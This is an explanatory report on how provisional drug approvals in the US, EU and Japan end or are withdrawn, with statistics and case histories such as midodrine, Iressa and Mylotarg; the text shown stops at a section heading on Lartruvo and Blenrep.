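# Conditional and time-limited drug approvals: how often they lapse or are withdrawn

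## How a provisional drug approval is supposed to end

A provisional drug approval lets a company sell a medicine before trials have shown that it helps patients, on condition that the company supplies that evidence later. The United States began granting such approvals in 1992, in response to the HIV/AIDS crisis. The European Union and Japan later created their own schemes. During declared emergencies, the United States also uses a faster permission, the emergency use authorization. Some medicines sold under these schemes will turn out not to work, and their approvals are then supposed to end. The schemes differ in what happens to an approval by law if nobody acts.

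### Ordinary approval and the provisional bargain

To get ordinary approval, a company tests its drug in trials and submits the results to a regulator, which in the United States is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The company may sell the drug only once the regulator has judged that its benefits outweigh its risks. These trials usually measure the outcome that matters to the patient. According to FDA's *Accelerated Approval and Considerations for Determining Whether a Confirmatory Trial is Underway* (2025), a draft guidance for drug companies, they can also measure a substitute for that outcome if researchers have studied the substitute extensively. Blood pressure is the standard example. Many kinds of drugs that lower it have also reduced strokes, so a company can win ordinary approval by showing that its drug lowers blood pressure, without waiting to count strokes.

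For many diseases no such substitute exists, and a trial that waits for deaths or disability may need years and a great many patients. Accelerated approval, the US provisional scheme, gets around this with a surrogate endpoint: a measurement that stands in for how a patient feels, functions or survives. Nobody has to have established the link to the patient's health. FDA must find only that an effect on the surrogate is "reasonably likely to predict clinical benefit". (An early clinical result, such as a short-term benefit in a chronic disease, can sometimes play the same role.)

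FDA formally holds these drugs to the same standard as any other: substantial evidence of effectiveness from adequate and well-controlled trials (*Expedited Program for Serious Conditions*, 2024). That guidance was still a draft in May 2026, according to the trade publication Clinical Leader (2026). The company has to show that the drug changes the surrogate, but whether that change helps the patient remains a judgement, which can be wrong. FDA itself cites drugs that reduced premature heartbeats or raised HDL cholesterol but failed to bring the expected cardiovascular benefit.

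The maker must complete a confirmatory trial, which tests whether the expected benefit is real, in exchange for early sales. Patients get the drug sooner, by a median of 3.1 years for cancer treatments according to *Project Confirm*, an FDA initiative that tracks accelerated approvals in oncology. But the drug may not work, and because the early trials tend to be small or short, doctors know less about its rare and delayed side effects. This is why the scheme covers only serious conditions for which existing treatments are inadequate.

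*Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026), a review for a US institute that assesses the value of drugs, describes failure as a known risk of the scheme that the parties generally accept. FDA granted 278 accelerated approvals between 1992 and 2021. It should expect some of them to fail, and the scheme works only if those approvals end.

### From shrinking tumours to a survival trial

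Gilead Sciences' cancer drug sacituzumab govitecan (Trodelvy) went through the whole sequence. In 2021 FDA gave it accelerated approval for advanced urothelial cancer, which affects the bladder and urinary tract, because tumours had shrunk in some patients who took it. Tumour shrinkage is the usual surrogate in oncology because doctors can see it quickly, whereas a difference in survival may take years to emerge. FDA measures it as the overall response rate, and looks for shrinkage in enough patients and for long enough to matter.

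Gilead then had to find out whether patients lived longer. The confirmatory trial did not show that they did, and Kaltenboeck and colleagues recount that Gilead withdrew the use in urothelial cancer after discussions with FDA. The drug stayed on the market for breast cancer. Regulators call each approved use, defined by disease and patient group, an indication. One drug may have several, so a count of withdrawn indications will be larger than a count of drugs that left the market.

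A drug can shrink tumours without lengthening lives if the shrinkage is too slight or too brief. Kaltenboeck and colleagues also stress that a surrogate predicts benefit but does not measure harm, while survival reflects both. If a drug slows the cancer in some patients but its toxicity kills others, the tumour measurements can look good even though survival is no better than in the control group.

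Provisional approval also makes the confirmatory trial harder to run, because once a drug is on sale, patients have little reason to join a trial in which they might get a placebo or an older treatment. Companies often respond by running the trial in patients at an earlier stage of the same cancer, for whom the drug is not yet available. They can also run a single trial that measures the surrogate early, for the provisional approval, and the clinical outcome later. FDA and the maker agree on target dates at the time of approval, and the maker must now report progress about every 180 days. A trial that passes its agreed date without a final result is overdue.

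The confirming evidence can be a longer measurement of the same surrogate, rather than a survival result. For early HIV drugs, FDA granted accelerated approval based on 24 weeks of viral suppression and accepted 48 weeks as confirmation.

### What can happen next

If the evidence satisfies FDA, the agency releases the maker from its duty and the approval becomes an ordinary one, a change called conversion. Conversion was quick for the immunotherapy drug pembrolizumab (Keytruda), which received accelerated approval for advanced melanoma in 2014 and full approval in 2015.

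If the trial fails, the approval may be withdrawn. Most withdrawals are voluntary, meaning the maker requests them, though often only after FDA has suggested it. Kaltenboeck and colleagues counted only three cases in which a maker appealed against a proposed withdrawal.

Under US law, FDA can also withdraw an approval if the maker fails to pursue the confirmatory trial "with due diligence", so it does not have to wait for a negative result that may never come. This power matters because a company with a weak drug has a reason to delay the trial.

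A drug can also stay on sale without its benefit being confirmed. Eteplirsen (Exondys 51), for the muscle-wasting disease Duchenne muscular dystrophy, won accelerated approval in 2016. Its maker, Sarepta Therapeutics, has not produced confirmatory data within the time FDA specified and continues to sell it. In other cases, known as "dangling" approvals, the confirmatory trial has finished and failed but the drug is still sold. Obeticholic acid (Ocaliva), a liver drug, had a dangling approval for a while. FDA refused to convert it to full approval in 2024 but left the drug on the market while considering further data, then asked the maker to withdraw it in 2025 after new safety concerns.

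FDA argues that a dangling approval may reasonably stay in place when patients still lack alternatives, there is some explanation for the failed trial, and another trial is under way. That seems right for some drugs, but a maker can nearly always attempt this argument, since few trials fail without someone proposing a reason.

### If nobody acts

Every scheme has a default rule, which settles what happens to an approval if nobody acts.

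| Scheme | Default rule | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| US accelerated approval | Continues until someone ends it | FDA must start a withdrawal, or the maker must request one |
| EU conditional marketing authorisation | Lasts one year unless the maker renews it | The maker must apply for renewal and report on its progress |
| Japanese conditional and time-limited approval | Expires on a set date, at most seven years after approval | The maker must apply again and show efficacy |
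| US emergency use authorization | Lasts as long as the declaration behind it | The government must end the declaration, or FDA must revoke the authorization sooner |

In the United States, even a clear failure does not automatically end an accelerated approval. FDA "may" withdraw the approval if the maker neglects the confirmatory trial, the trial fails to verify the benefit, other evidence undermines the case that the drug is safe or effective, or the maker promotes the drug with false or misleading material. The agency must then send the maker notice and an explanation, invite public comment, and offer both a meeting with the head of the agency (or a delegate) and a written appeal. The maker can also ask for a committee of outside advisers if none has yet considered the matter. If the maker lets its deadlines pass without responding, FDA's draft guidance says the agency may treat it as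 having waived its rights, but the approval remains in force unless officials then decide to finalise the withdrawal.

In the EU, by contrast, a conditional authorisation is "valid for one year", according to *Conditional marketing authorisation*, a report by the European Medicines Agency, which assesses drugs for the EU. It comes with specific obligations, which are studies or other tasks that the maker must complete by set dates. Under the EU's 2006 regulation, the maker should apply for renewal six months before expiry, so the first application is due about six months after the authorisation begins. The agency should give its opinion within 90 days. The authorisation lapses if the maker doesn't apply, but if the maker applies on time, it remains valid until the European Commission decides, even if the decision comes after the expiry date.

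EU regulators can renew a conditional authorisation before the evidence is complete. PPRI's *Conditional marketing authorisation* explains that the maker submits an interim report on its obligations, and regulators can change an obligation or its deadline. An authorisation that nominally lasts a year can therefore, in principle, continue for many. Once the maker has met its obligations, the authorisation can become a standard one, which is the European counterpart of conversion. The EU published a new pharmaceutical regulation on 3 December 2026, but most of its provisions will apply only from December 2028, according to EPTRI's *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted* (2026).

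Japan's conditional and time-limited approval for cell and gene therapies comes closest to expiring automatically. The maker must submit a new application with evidence of efficacy before the approval's end date. An interim report of good progress is not enough to make the approval permanent.

Emergency use authorization differs from these schemes because it allows a product to be used during a declared emergency without approving it. The authorization ends when the declaration does, though FDA can revoke it earlier based on evidence about the product. The maker has no fixed deadline for confirming a benefit.

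Some FDA officials have argued that time-limited approvals have advantages over their own system. *FDA officials look outward to improve the expedited drug approval process* (Oakes, 2022) describes a comparison by Gautam Mehta, an FDA reviewer, and colleagues. They observed that time limits in the EU, the UK, Switzerland and Australia put the burden on the company to confirm a drug's benefit on time, whereas the FDA has to begin "a resource-intensive withdrawal process". They also thought that a time-limited scheme would need some flexibility, because trials run into unforeseen problems.

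The argument that an expiry date puts the burden on the company is persuasive up to a point, because a company that must file something to keep its revenue will file it. But the date can lose much of its effect if regulators extend it whenever a trial is late, since it then leads only to regular reviews of the delay. The text of a default rule doesn't show how often this happens.

### Reading a withdrawal count

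If a regulator has granted a hundred provisional approvals and only five have ended, the count alone doesn't show why. The regulator may have chosen well, so that nearly all the drugs work. Alternatively, many of the drugs may have failed their trials and stayed on sale, or most of the trials may not have finished, in which case it is too early to say.

The share of US accelerated approvals that end in withdrawal depends on how unfinished trials are counted. In *Trends and postmarketing outcomes of accelerated approvals*, an analysis covering 1992 to 2025, 60% of indications had a verified benefit, 14% had ended in withdrawal, and 26% were still in confirmatory trials. Excluding the pending indications raises the withdrawn share to about 19%. If they are counted, the share would end up between 14%, if none are withdrawn, and 40%, if all are. The pending group probably isn't a random sample,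 since slow trials and second attempts after a failure accumulate there.

A separate problem is that some approvals remain in place after a confirmatory trial fails. Oakes reported that in 2021 FDA officials identified ten indications for one class of cancer immunotherapy where trials had not confirmed a benefit but sales continued. A regulator can also keep its withdrawal count low by readily converting provisional approvals to full ones. Kaltenboeck and colleagues cite a study of cancer drugs that won accelerated approval between 2013 and 2017 because they delayed the growth or spread of tumours. Of those that later converted, a third had not shown longer survival or better quality of life.

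A useful drug can also fail its trial. In many cancer trials, patients in the comparison group switch to the new drug once their disease worsens, which narrows any difference in survival. A high withdrawal rate might therefore reflect prompt enforcement, poor initial selection of drugs, or trials that were bad at detecting real benefits.

The share of approvals that end, set beside the shares that have converted or remain open, is more informative when reported with the time to withdrawal. Time from approval to withdrawal shows how long patients could receive a drug whose benefit nobody ever confirmed, but it combines the wait for the trial with the wait for someone to act on it. Time from the failed trial to withdrawal measures only the second wait, which a default rule could most directly shorten. Oakes reports a median of 8.8 years to withdrawal, against 3.4 years to verification of benefit.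 Slow trials, slow withdrawals or both could explain the gap.

Kaltenboeck and colleagues cite an analysis in which the average time to withdrawal for cancer indications fell from 9.5 years in 1992–2013 to 3.2 years in 2014–2024. Some of that improvement is probably real, since the FDA began pressing manufacturers harder in 2021. But recent averages are biased towards quick withdrawals because slower ones haven't happened yet. A drug approved in 2018 but not withdrawn until 2030, for example, cannot yet be counted.

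## 1992–2010: accelerated approval begins in the United States and few drugs are withdrawn

Accelerated approval grew out of the HIV/AIDS epidemic. The US Kefauver Act of 1962 required companies to show in rigorous trials that a drug worked, and Kaltenboeck and colleagues explain that those standards delayed access to treatments for a fatal disease. AIDS activists demanded earlier access and demonstrated outside FDA's headquarters in 1988. The first drug to benefit was the HIV treatment zalcitabine (Hivid), according to *New Drug Approval* (2009), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. FDA approved Hivid in June 1992 because of its effect on laboratory markers such as the count of infection-fighting white blood cells, and issued its rule for such approvals that December. Congress wrote the pathway into statute in the Food and Drug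 Administration Modernization Act of 1997, which also made companies report every year on the studies they still had to do.

### The 1992 rule

The rule required well-controlled trials to show an effect on a surrogate endpoint reasonably likely to predict clinical benefit, the same test FDA applies today. According to the Code of Federal Regulations (2001), epidemiology, experience with other treatments or knowledge of the disease could support the link between the surrogate endpoint and clinical benefit.

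The maker then had to study the drug further, "with due diligence", in trials that met the same standard. FDA expected that these trials would "usually" be under way already at the time of approval. That suited HIV drugs, whose makers could extend the original trial, but it suited cancer drugs badly because FDA approved most of them on trials with no comparison group, in patients whose tumours had resisted other treatment. The company therefore had to design a new randomised trial and recruit new patients.

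The rule did not define due diligence or set a time limit for the confirmatory trial. FDA could put dates in the approval letter, but officials told GAO that they had not always done so before 2001.

The rule allowed FDA to withdraw an approval but never required it to. The grounds, which still apply, include a failed or neglected confirmatory trial, and safety restrictions that prove inadequate or that the maker ignores. The Code of Federal Regulations sets matching grounds for biological products, such as vaccines and antibodies, under *Withdrawal procedures*.

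### The original withdrawal procedure

To end an approval against the maker's wishes, FDA had to go through five steps:

1. The director of FDA's drug centre sent the maker a notice, ordinarily a letter, proposing withdrawal and giving the reasons.
2. The maker had 15 days to request a hearing in writing and 30 days to submit the data it meant to rely on. If it missed the first deadline, it lost its right to a hearing.
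3. FDA announced the hearing in the Federal Register, the government's official journal.
4. The centre and the maker appeared before a presiding officer and a committee of outside advisers. Up to three representatives of each side could question speakers, and the committee advised the Commissioner, who heads FDA.
5. The Commissioner decided.

The drug stayed on sale throughout. The maker had deadlines to meet after it received a notice, but the centre had no deadline for sending the notice and the Commissioner had no deadline for deciding.

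FDA considered this an expedited procedure. The 1992 rule let staff who argued for an action also advise the official who decided on it, which FDA's more formal hearings normally don't allow. But a maker could demand a hearing even if outside advisers had already considered its drug. That lengthened later disputes, including the one over the breast cancer drug Avastin, according to the trade publication Pink Sheet's *Accelerated Approval*. Congress changed the procedure in 2022.

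### What GAO found in 2009

From June 1992 to November 2008, FDA granted accelerated approval to 90 applications, covering 64 drugs. Cancer drugs made up 26% of the approvals in 1992–2000 and 59% in 2001–2008, while the share for HIV drugs fell from 48% to 18%. This shift delayed confirming evidence. Of the 23 studies that took more than five years to satisfy FDA, 14 were for cancer drugs and only two for HIV drugs.

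FDA had required 144 confirmatory studies in all. GAO obtained their status as of December 2008:

| Status | Studies |
|---|---|
| Completed, and accepted by FDA | 73 |
| Released: FDA no longer thought the study feasible or useful | 19 |
| Report submitted, awaiting FDA's decision | 16 |
| Under way and on schedule | 17 |
| Under way but behind schedule | 10 |
| Not started | 7 |
| Stopped early, with no report yet | 2 |

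FDA classed the first two groups, 64% of the studies, as "closed", and in its reply to GAO it described nearly two-thirds of the required trials as complete. This overstated the share completed, because FDA had accepted results from only 51% of the studies and had excused companies from finishing the other 19 it counted.

Two of the studies that had not started may never start. They concern Levaquin, an antibiotic approved for inhalation anthrax, and the maker cannot ethically test it on people for that use unless an attack or another widespread exposure occurs. Most of the other open studies were fairly recent, but 15 had been open for more than five years. For 36 of the 90 applications, the maker had not yet met the requirement to confirm the drug's benefit.

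FDA could not easily tell when a trial fell behind. Its database lacked basic dates, so staff had to search several systems and paper files to answer GAO's questions. GAO also examined a sample of 35 studies. For 19 of them, FDA's medical reviewers had never reviewed just over half of the annual progress reports. Companies had filed reports late for 12 studies, and FDA had sent a formal letter about one of those.

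In 17 years, FDA had never used its power to withdraw an accelerated approval when a trial failed or was not done. It had also never imposed the fines that Congress authorized in 2007. Officials acknowledged that they had no criteria for deciding when a company was taking too long. FDA disagreed with GAO's recommendation that it specify the conditions for using expedited withdrawal.

### Why FDA hesitated

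In a letter that GAO published with the review, FDA defended its record, writing that accelerated approval had given millions of patients earlier access to treatment and that more than half of the drugs had already converted to full approval.

For the rest, FDA argued that it had to judge each case separately. A trial might be late because patients were hard to enroll, rather than through neglect, and it might fail because it was poorly designed or because the drug helped only some patients. Some drugs were also the only approved treatment for their disease, so withdrawing them would leave patients without an approved treatment. FDA said it could commit in advance to withdrawal only where a trial clearly showed harm, and that further clarification would be "difficult, if not impossible".

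GAO replied that confirmatory trials are meant to establish benefit, not safety, and that guidance could still allow for unusual cases. GAO's argument was stronger. FDA's considerations are all valid, and any of them might justify leaving a particular drug on the market. But if the agency will not say how long a trial can take before it is too late, a company has little reason to think that a slow trial puts its approval at risk.

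### Midodrine: a proposal to withdraw that came to nothing

Midodrine (ProAmatine) treats orthostatic hypotension, a fall in blood pressure on standing that causes dizziness and fainting. FDA approved it in September 1996 because it raised patients' systolic blood pressure one minute after they stood up. FDA accepts lower blood pressure as proof of benefit in people with hypertension, but the agency was not certain that raising low blood pressure would relieve symptoms, so it required the maker to run trials that measured outcomes such as symptoms.

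Shire, the company responsible for the drug, ran trials. FDA saw hints of a benefit but did not consider the trials adequate. US sales of ProAmatine reached about $258 million by the end of 2008. Shire had the market to itself until 2003, after which FDA approved five generic versions, still without confirmation that the drug helped. The generics probably made a confirmatory trial harder to obtain, since any company that paid for one would also be confirming the value of its competitors' tablets.

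FDA began pressing the companies in 2007. Karst (2010) describes the correspondence in *FDA Issues NOOH Proposing to Withdraw All Midodrine HCl Approvals*, a post on a blog about FDA law. The agency first raised the possibility of generic makers running the studies, and in 2008 it threatened to withdraw the drug. According to GAO, it also offered three years of exclusive sales to a company whose study confirmed the benefit. In August 2009 FDA required companies to enrol half the patients by 12 April 2010 and all of them by 12 June, then submit full reports by 12 October.

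No company met the enrolment dates. On 16 August 2010, FDA proposed to withdraw midodrine, almost 14 years after approving it. According to Diagnostic and Interventional Cardiology's *FDA Proposes Withdrawal of Low Blood Pressure Drug* (2010), this was the agency's first such notice for an accelerated approval. Shire could request a hearing, while the generic makers could only comment and attend as non-parties.

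Shire didn't at first plan to oppose the withdrawal. It had told FDA the previous November that it would withdraw ProAmatine at the end of September 2010, according to BioCentury's *ProAmatine midodrine hydrocholride regulatory update* (2010). Doctors and patients objected. The Heart Rhythm Society warned that withdrawal would harm the care of about 100,000 people, according to Cardiovascular Business' *HRS, FDA express views over proposed midodrine withdrawal*. The American Society of Nephrology joined other medical societies in asking FDA to keep the drug available. The societies conceded that they had no clinical data and relied on the experience of their roughly 60,000 members.

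FDA answered that its notice was not a withdrawal and that patients could still get midodrine while it sought the data. Shire then reversed its decision and said it would appeal, BioCentury reported. The dispute ended when Shire agreed to run two more trials. In February 2012 FDA deferred the withdrawal until those trials were done, according to a drug monograph from Skyscape, and in 2014 it extended the deadline for final results to March 2015.

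In one of the trials, Shire randomly assigned 67 people who already took midodrine to receive either their usual dose or a placebo on a single morning. Investigators then checked whether dizziness and near-fainting returned when the patients stood. According to the EU Clinical Trials Register's *A Phase 4, Randomized-withdrawal, Double-blind, Placebo controlled, Parallel-group Study* (2015), 44% of the placebo group lost their response, compared with 30% of those who stayed on midodrine. The difference could easily be due to chance (P = 0.31), but the trial was too small to rule out a useful effect because its confidence interval ran from 38 percentage points in midodrine's favour to 10 points against it. In the other trial, which used a tilt table to bring patients upright, patients lasted longer before nearly fainting when they were on midodrine.

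FDA proposed withdrawing midodrine in 2010, but in October 2019 Pink Sheet still described the questions about the drug's efficacy as unresolved. That same month, FDA stated in *Determination That PROAMATINE (Midodrine Hydrochloride) Tablets* (2019) that the brand had not left the market for reasons of safety or effectiveness. This finding allowed the agency to approve new generic versions.

An expiry date might have produced the trials sooner, especially if it had fallen before 2003, while Shire still had exclusive sales to protect. It probably wouldn't have spared FDA the protests, because patients who believe they need a drug to stay upright will object to losing it whether the approval is withdrawn or lapses.

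### Iressa: restricted, withdrawn and approved again

FDA used a less drastic option than withdrawal for the lung cancer drug gefitinib (Iressa). The agency approved Iressa in May 2003 because the drug significantly shrank tumours in about 10% of patients. In December 2004, FDA announced that a trial in 1,700 patients had found no improvement in survival.

By then a similar drug, erlotinib (Tarceva), had been shown to lengthen survival, so new patients had an alternative. FDA directed them to proven treatments and restricted Iressa mainly to people who were already taking it and whose doctors believed it was helping. FDA justified not going further by pointing to individual patients with end-stage disease whose large tumours had shrunk and who had lived longer than expected. It suggested that genetic differences between tumours might explain why some people responded so well and others not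 at all.

The manufacturer, AstraZeneca, gave up the approval in 2012. But FDA's suggestion turned out to be right, and in 2015 the agency approved Iressa again for patients whose tumours carry particular mutations in the EGFR gene. The benefit probably did not show in the earlier trial because the trial also included many patients who could not respond.

The restriction on Iressa looks like a sensible compromise, because it protected most new patients from an unproven drug without taking it away from those who seemed to be doing well. It also complicates the withdrawal count, because in 2009 Iressa still had its approval even though few new patients could get it.

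### Mylotarg: the first withdrawal

Karst believed that gemtuzumab ozogamicin (Mylotarg), a treatment for acute myeloid leukaemia, was the first accelerated approval to be withdrawn because of a failed or neglected trial. FDA approved it in May 2000 because it cleared the cancer from some patients' blood and bone marrow. More than eight years later, its only confirmatory trial was still running and was expected to finish in October 2014.

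The investigators stopped the trial early after finding no benefit from adding Mylotarg to chemotherapy and more deaths in the group that received it. Pfizer, which then owned the drug, voluntarily withdrew it in 2010, so FDA did not need to hold a hearing. FDA had told GAO that it would be willing to act in this kind of case, where a trial suggests harm as well as a lack of benefit.

In 2017, after further trials, FDA approved Mylotarg again at a lower dose and on a different schedule. The evidence in 2010 counted against the dose that patients were then receiving, so the later approval doesn't show that the withdrawal was a mistake. But for seven years, people who might have benefited from the lower dose had no approved way to get it.

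Iressa and Mylotarg both regained approval after researchers found the right patients or the right dose. Large companies owned both drugs and could afford to keep studying them. A small company with a single product might have abandoned the research when sales stopped, and FDA would then never have learned whether it had removed a useful drug.

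## 2006–2026: Europe's one-year authorisations and their renewals

The European Union has put an expiry date on its conditional approvals from the start, but regulators have ended very few of them. One drug kept its conditional status for more than ten years.

Two laws govern the scheme. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 726/2004* (2004) lays down how the EU authorises medicines centrally and sets the one-year term. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EC) No 507/2006* (2006) contains the detailed rules. A committee of the European Medicines Agency (EMA) assesses each medicine and gives an opinion, and then the Commission, the EU's executive, decides.

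### What a maker must show

A medicine can qualify if it is for a life-threatening or seriously debilitating disease, a rare disease, or an officially recognised public health emergency. EMA's committee must also find that:

1. the medicine's benefits outweigh its risks on the evidence so far;
2. the maker is likely to be able to supply the missing clinical data;
3. the medicine meets an unmet need, either because no satisfactory treatment exists or because it offers a major advantage over those that do;
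4. the benefit to public health of having the medicine now outweighs the risk of not yet having all the data.

Europe's conditional authorisation is broader than accelerated approval in the United States, because the early evidence does not have to rest on a surrogate endpoint. According to EMA's *Guideline on the scientific application and the practical arrangements* (2016), the missing data might instead be longer follow-up, a larger safety database or results from an important subgroup of patients.

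The second condition could screen out makers who are unlikely to finish their trials, but EMA has rarely relied on it. The agency's ten-year review (July 2006 to June 2016) includes 22 applications for which the committee discussed a conditional authorisation that was never granted. Only one of these cases involved doubts that the maker could supply the data. In 19, the committee had already decided that the benefits did not outweigh the risks.

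Of the 30 conditional authorisations granted in that decade, makers had requested only 14 at the outset. Conditional authorisation was first proposed during the assessment in another 14 cases, and in the other two only when the committee re-examined its opinion. Some of these applications were probably too weak for an ordinary authorisation. Bloem, Mantel-Teeuwisse and colleagues (2019), in *Postauthorization Changes to Specific Obligations of Conditionally Authorized Medicines*, found that using the scheme as a "rescue option" was associated with later changes to the maker's obligations.

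### How one year becomes ten

Under EMA's guideline, the interim report submitted with each renewal application should give the number of patients enrolled, the pace of enrolment at each centre, any expected delays and whatever results the maker can release without compromising the trial. The first application is due halfway through the first year, so the first report can seldom contain much more than recruitment figures.

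At renewal, the committee assesses whether the medicine's benefits still outweigh its risks, not whether the maker has finished its trials. The guideline allows a later due date for an obligation only for reasons nobody could have foreseen at authorisation, and only if the benefit to patients of having the medicine still outweighs the risk from the remaining uncertainty.

The 2006 regulation sets no limit on the number of renewals, although its preamble says that an authorisation is not intended "to remain conditional indefinitely". An authorisation stays valid while a renewal is pending because, according to the preamble, the Commission did not want medicines to leave the market "except for reasons related to public health". The Commission therefore designed the one-year term to force a review without accidentally removing a medicine from the market.

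Many authorisations need repeated renewals even if the maker meets every deadline. In *Conditional approval of oncology medicines in Europe (2017–2022)*, Urroz-Elizalde, Moraga-Alapont and colleagues (2026) followed all 26 cancer medicines that received conditional authorisation in those years. Nine of them had their last obligation due more than five years after authorisation, so they would need at least five renewals before the final data were due.

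The standard authorisation that follows conversion lasts five years and, after one renewal, usually has no end date.

### EMA's ten-year review

By June 2016, 11 of the first 30 conditional authorisations had converted to standard ones and 17 were still conditional. Companies had withdrawn the other two, which covered pandemic influenza vaccines, for commercial reasons. The Commission had not revoked or suspended any.

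Conversion to a standard authorisation took a median of 4.2 years. The cancer drug Sutent was quickest, at about six months, because a large trial was already under way when the Commission authorised it. Another cancer drug, Vectibix, took just over seven years.

EMA was fairly satisfied with how makers had met their obligations. Of 83 obligations, 59 had kept their original due date and 11 had received more than an extra year. The reasons varied a good deal:

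- For the lymphoma drug Adcetris, EMA allowed five more years because so few people have the cancer in question.
- For the lung cancer drug Xalkori, it allowed more than three years so that the survival data could mature.
- For Tyverb, a breast cancer drug, the maker stopped a trial on the spread of cancer to the brain because this was happening less often than expected. EMA accepted combined data from three other trials.

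EMA argues that such delays can reflect deadlines that were strict at first and then extended for makers who justified it. That is reasonable for Xalkori, because survival data take time to collect. It is less convincing where the replacement evidence was weaker, as with the epilepsy drug Diacomit. Its maker originally had to run a randomised placebo-controlled trial, but the consortium running it disbanded, approvals were slow, and new data suggested that the trial would probably not answer the question anyway. The committee then accepted observational data, which are much less able to separate a drug's effect from other differences between patients.

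According to the review, later evidence had confirmed that the benefits outweighed the risks for every conditionally authorised product where the question had been settled. But this result depends on what EMA asked makers to confirm. Of the 77 clinical studies it had required, 28 had no comparison group, and 29 measured the same outcome as the original trials or a related one. A maker could therefore meet its obligations without showing that patients lived longer or felt better.

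The independent drug bulletin Prescrire (2017) made a similar complaint. EMA had praised conditional authorisation for bringing medicines to market about four years sooner. Prescrire asked how patients had benefited or been harmed in those four years, and argued that nobody would find out unless EMA became more demanding.

### How late the data arrive

EMA counted only four of 57 completed obligations as more than a month late, and makers completed another 20 over a month early. Outside researchers studying the same period found far more delay. Bloem and colleagues examined 69 obligations for 26 medicines authorised between 2006 and 2016 and found that makers submitted data late for 55%. Regulators had changed 27 of the obligations, though only four of the changes were substantial.

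*Characteristics and follow-up of postmarketing studies of conditionally authorized medicines* (2016) compared the studies' due dates with their completion dates in public trial registers. Of the 34 studies that could be followed, makers had completed 26, but only 17 on time. The median study finished 274 days later than expected, and the middle half ranged from 121 days early to 556 days late.

Much of the disagreement probably comes from using different deadlines. EMA appears to have compared each submission with the due date in force at the time, which it may already have moved. A company that uses all of a five-year extension is on time by that measure. The original date is more useful to patients and doctors because it shows how long they were supposed to go without an answer.

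The annual renewals may still reduce delays, because a maker that has to explain its progress every year, with its authorisation at stake, has a clear reason to keep a trial moving. *Approval of Cancer Drugs With Uncertain Therapeutic Value*, a comparison of Europe and the United States, examined obligations attached to conditional and ordinary authorisations as of December 2018. In Europe, the median delay was six months for conditional authorisations and 29 months for ordinary ones. However, the comparison covers few medicines, and EMA may attach different kinds of study to ordinary authorisations.

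### Counts since 2016

The scheme has grown quickly. *Balancing ethical norms and duties for the introduction of new medicines* (Maksimova, van Thiel and colleagues, 2024) reports 89 conditional authorisations by the end of 2023, nearly half of them from the previous four years. EMA (2026) lists eight favourable opinions in each of 2024 and 2025, and four in early 2026. If the Commission followed them all, the total by then was about 109.

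No study has followed all of these to their outcomes. The widest count, by Manellari, Musazzi and colleagues, in *Marketing authorisations for unmet medical needs*, covers 71 medicines other than vaccines up to November 2022. The groups in this table overlap:

| Group | Authorised | Converted | Ended while conditional | Still conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All medicines, to June 2016 (EMA's review) | 30 | 11 | 2 | 17 |
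| Medicines other than vaccines, to November 2022 (Manellari and colleagues) | 71 | 33 | 3 | 35 |
| Cancer medicines authorised 2017–2022, as of March 2025 (Urroz-Elizalde and colleagues) | 26 | 10 | 2 | 14 |

Of the three medicines in the second group that lost their authorisation, two did so for commercial reasons and one, the cancer drug Lartruvo, for lack of efficacy. Commercial reasons can include disappointing data, which make a drug harder to sell. None of the three authorisations expired because the maker did not apply for renewal. Manellari and colleagues found one such case, the gene therapy Glybera, but it had a five-year authorisation under a separate scheme for medicines whose makers can never be expected to supply full data.

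Manellari and colleagues conclude that regulators judge benefits and risks well under the scheme. The early years partly support this, since every non-vaccine conditional authorisation granted from 2006 to 2013 eventually converted to a standard one. But about half of the 71 medicines were still conditional at the time of the count, and any failures among those had not yet had time to appear.

Their average conversion time of 4.0 years (median 3.0) is probably too low because it also leaves out every medicine still waiting to convert. Urroz-Elizalde and colleagues accounted for such medicines and estimated a median of 4.5 years until a cancer medicine either converted or left the market.

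Makers that already had a large comparative trial under way at authorisation converted their authorisations soonest, after 2.4 years on average. Those that had not submitted such a trial took 3.3 years. Those that had already completed one took 5.3 years, perhaps because the questions that remain after a large trial are hard to answer.

Of the 14 cancer medicines still conditional in March 2025, ten had not yet reached the last due date set for their obligations at authorisation, so their long conditional status was planned. The other four were past that date, the breast cancer drug trastuzumab deruxtecan by three years. Regulators may have set new dates since, so the makers did not necessarily break their obligations.

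European figures also miss some failures because they count medicines, whereas US figures count indications. The clearest example is vandetanib (Caprelsa), for a type of thyroid cancer. The Commission authorised it in 2012 after it delayed tumour growth in a trial, but EMA was unsure whether it helped patients without a RET gene mutation. The maker had to run a trial comparing patients with and without the mutation, which it expected to take 38 months. Suitable patients were hard to find, and by 2016 EMA had extended the deadline by almost five years.

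Caprelsa counts as a conversion because the maker met its obligation in 2022. But regulators also removed its use in patients without the mutation, who had been able to receive it for about a decade. The ovarian cancer drug rucaparib (Rubraca) also counts as a conversion in 2022, although Maksimova and colleagues report that it lost its indication for patients who had already tried at least two other treatments. Both lost uses could have appeared as withdrawals in the US statistics.

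### When a maker misses an obligation

Under EMA's guideline in 2016, regulators could not remove Caprelsa simply because its trial was late. A missed obligation was a reason to doubt the medicine. The committee "may consider that the positive benefit-risk balance is not confirmed", and could then recommend action. Regulators therefore had to connect the delay to the medicine's benefits and risks, which was probably difficult if the early results still looked good and nothing new had contradicted them.

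A medicine could lose its authorisation this way. Manellari and colleagues cite Onsenal, authorised under the separate scheme for exceptional circumstances, which left the market after the maker failed to meet its obligations.

An amendment of December 2018 made the power explicit. Under Article 20a of the current text of Regulation 726/2004 (EUR-Lex, 2022), if EMA concludes that a maker has failed to comply with the obligations of a conditional authorisation, the Commission "shall adopt a decision to vary, suspend or revoke" the authorisation. Regulators no longer have to argue that the medicine's risks outweigh its benefits.

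This is stricter than US law, under which FDA "may" withdraw an approval if the maker neglects its trial. It still does not guarantee that a medicine leaves the market, because the Commission can instead vary the authorisation, for instance by narrowing the approved use. And a maker fails to comply only if it misses a deadline that EMA has refused to move. Regulators kept postponing Caprelsa's deadline, so Article 20a might have made no difference in that case.

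### Lartruvo and Blenrep: gone within four years

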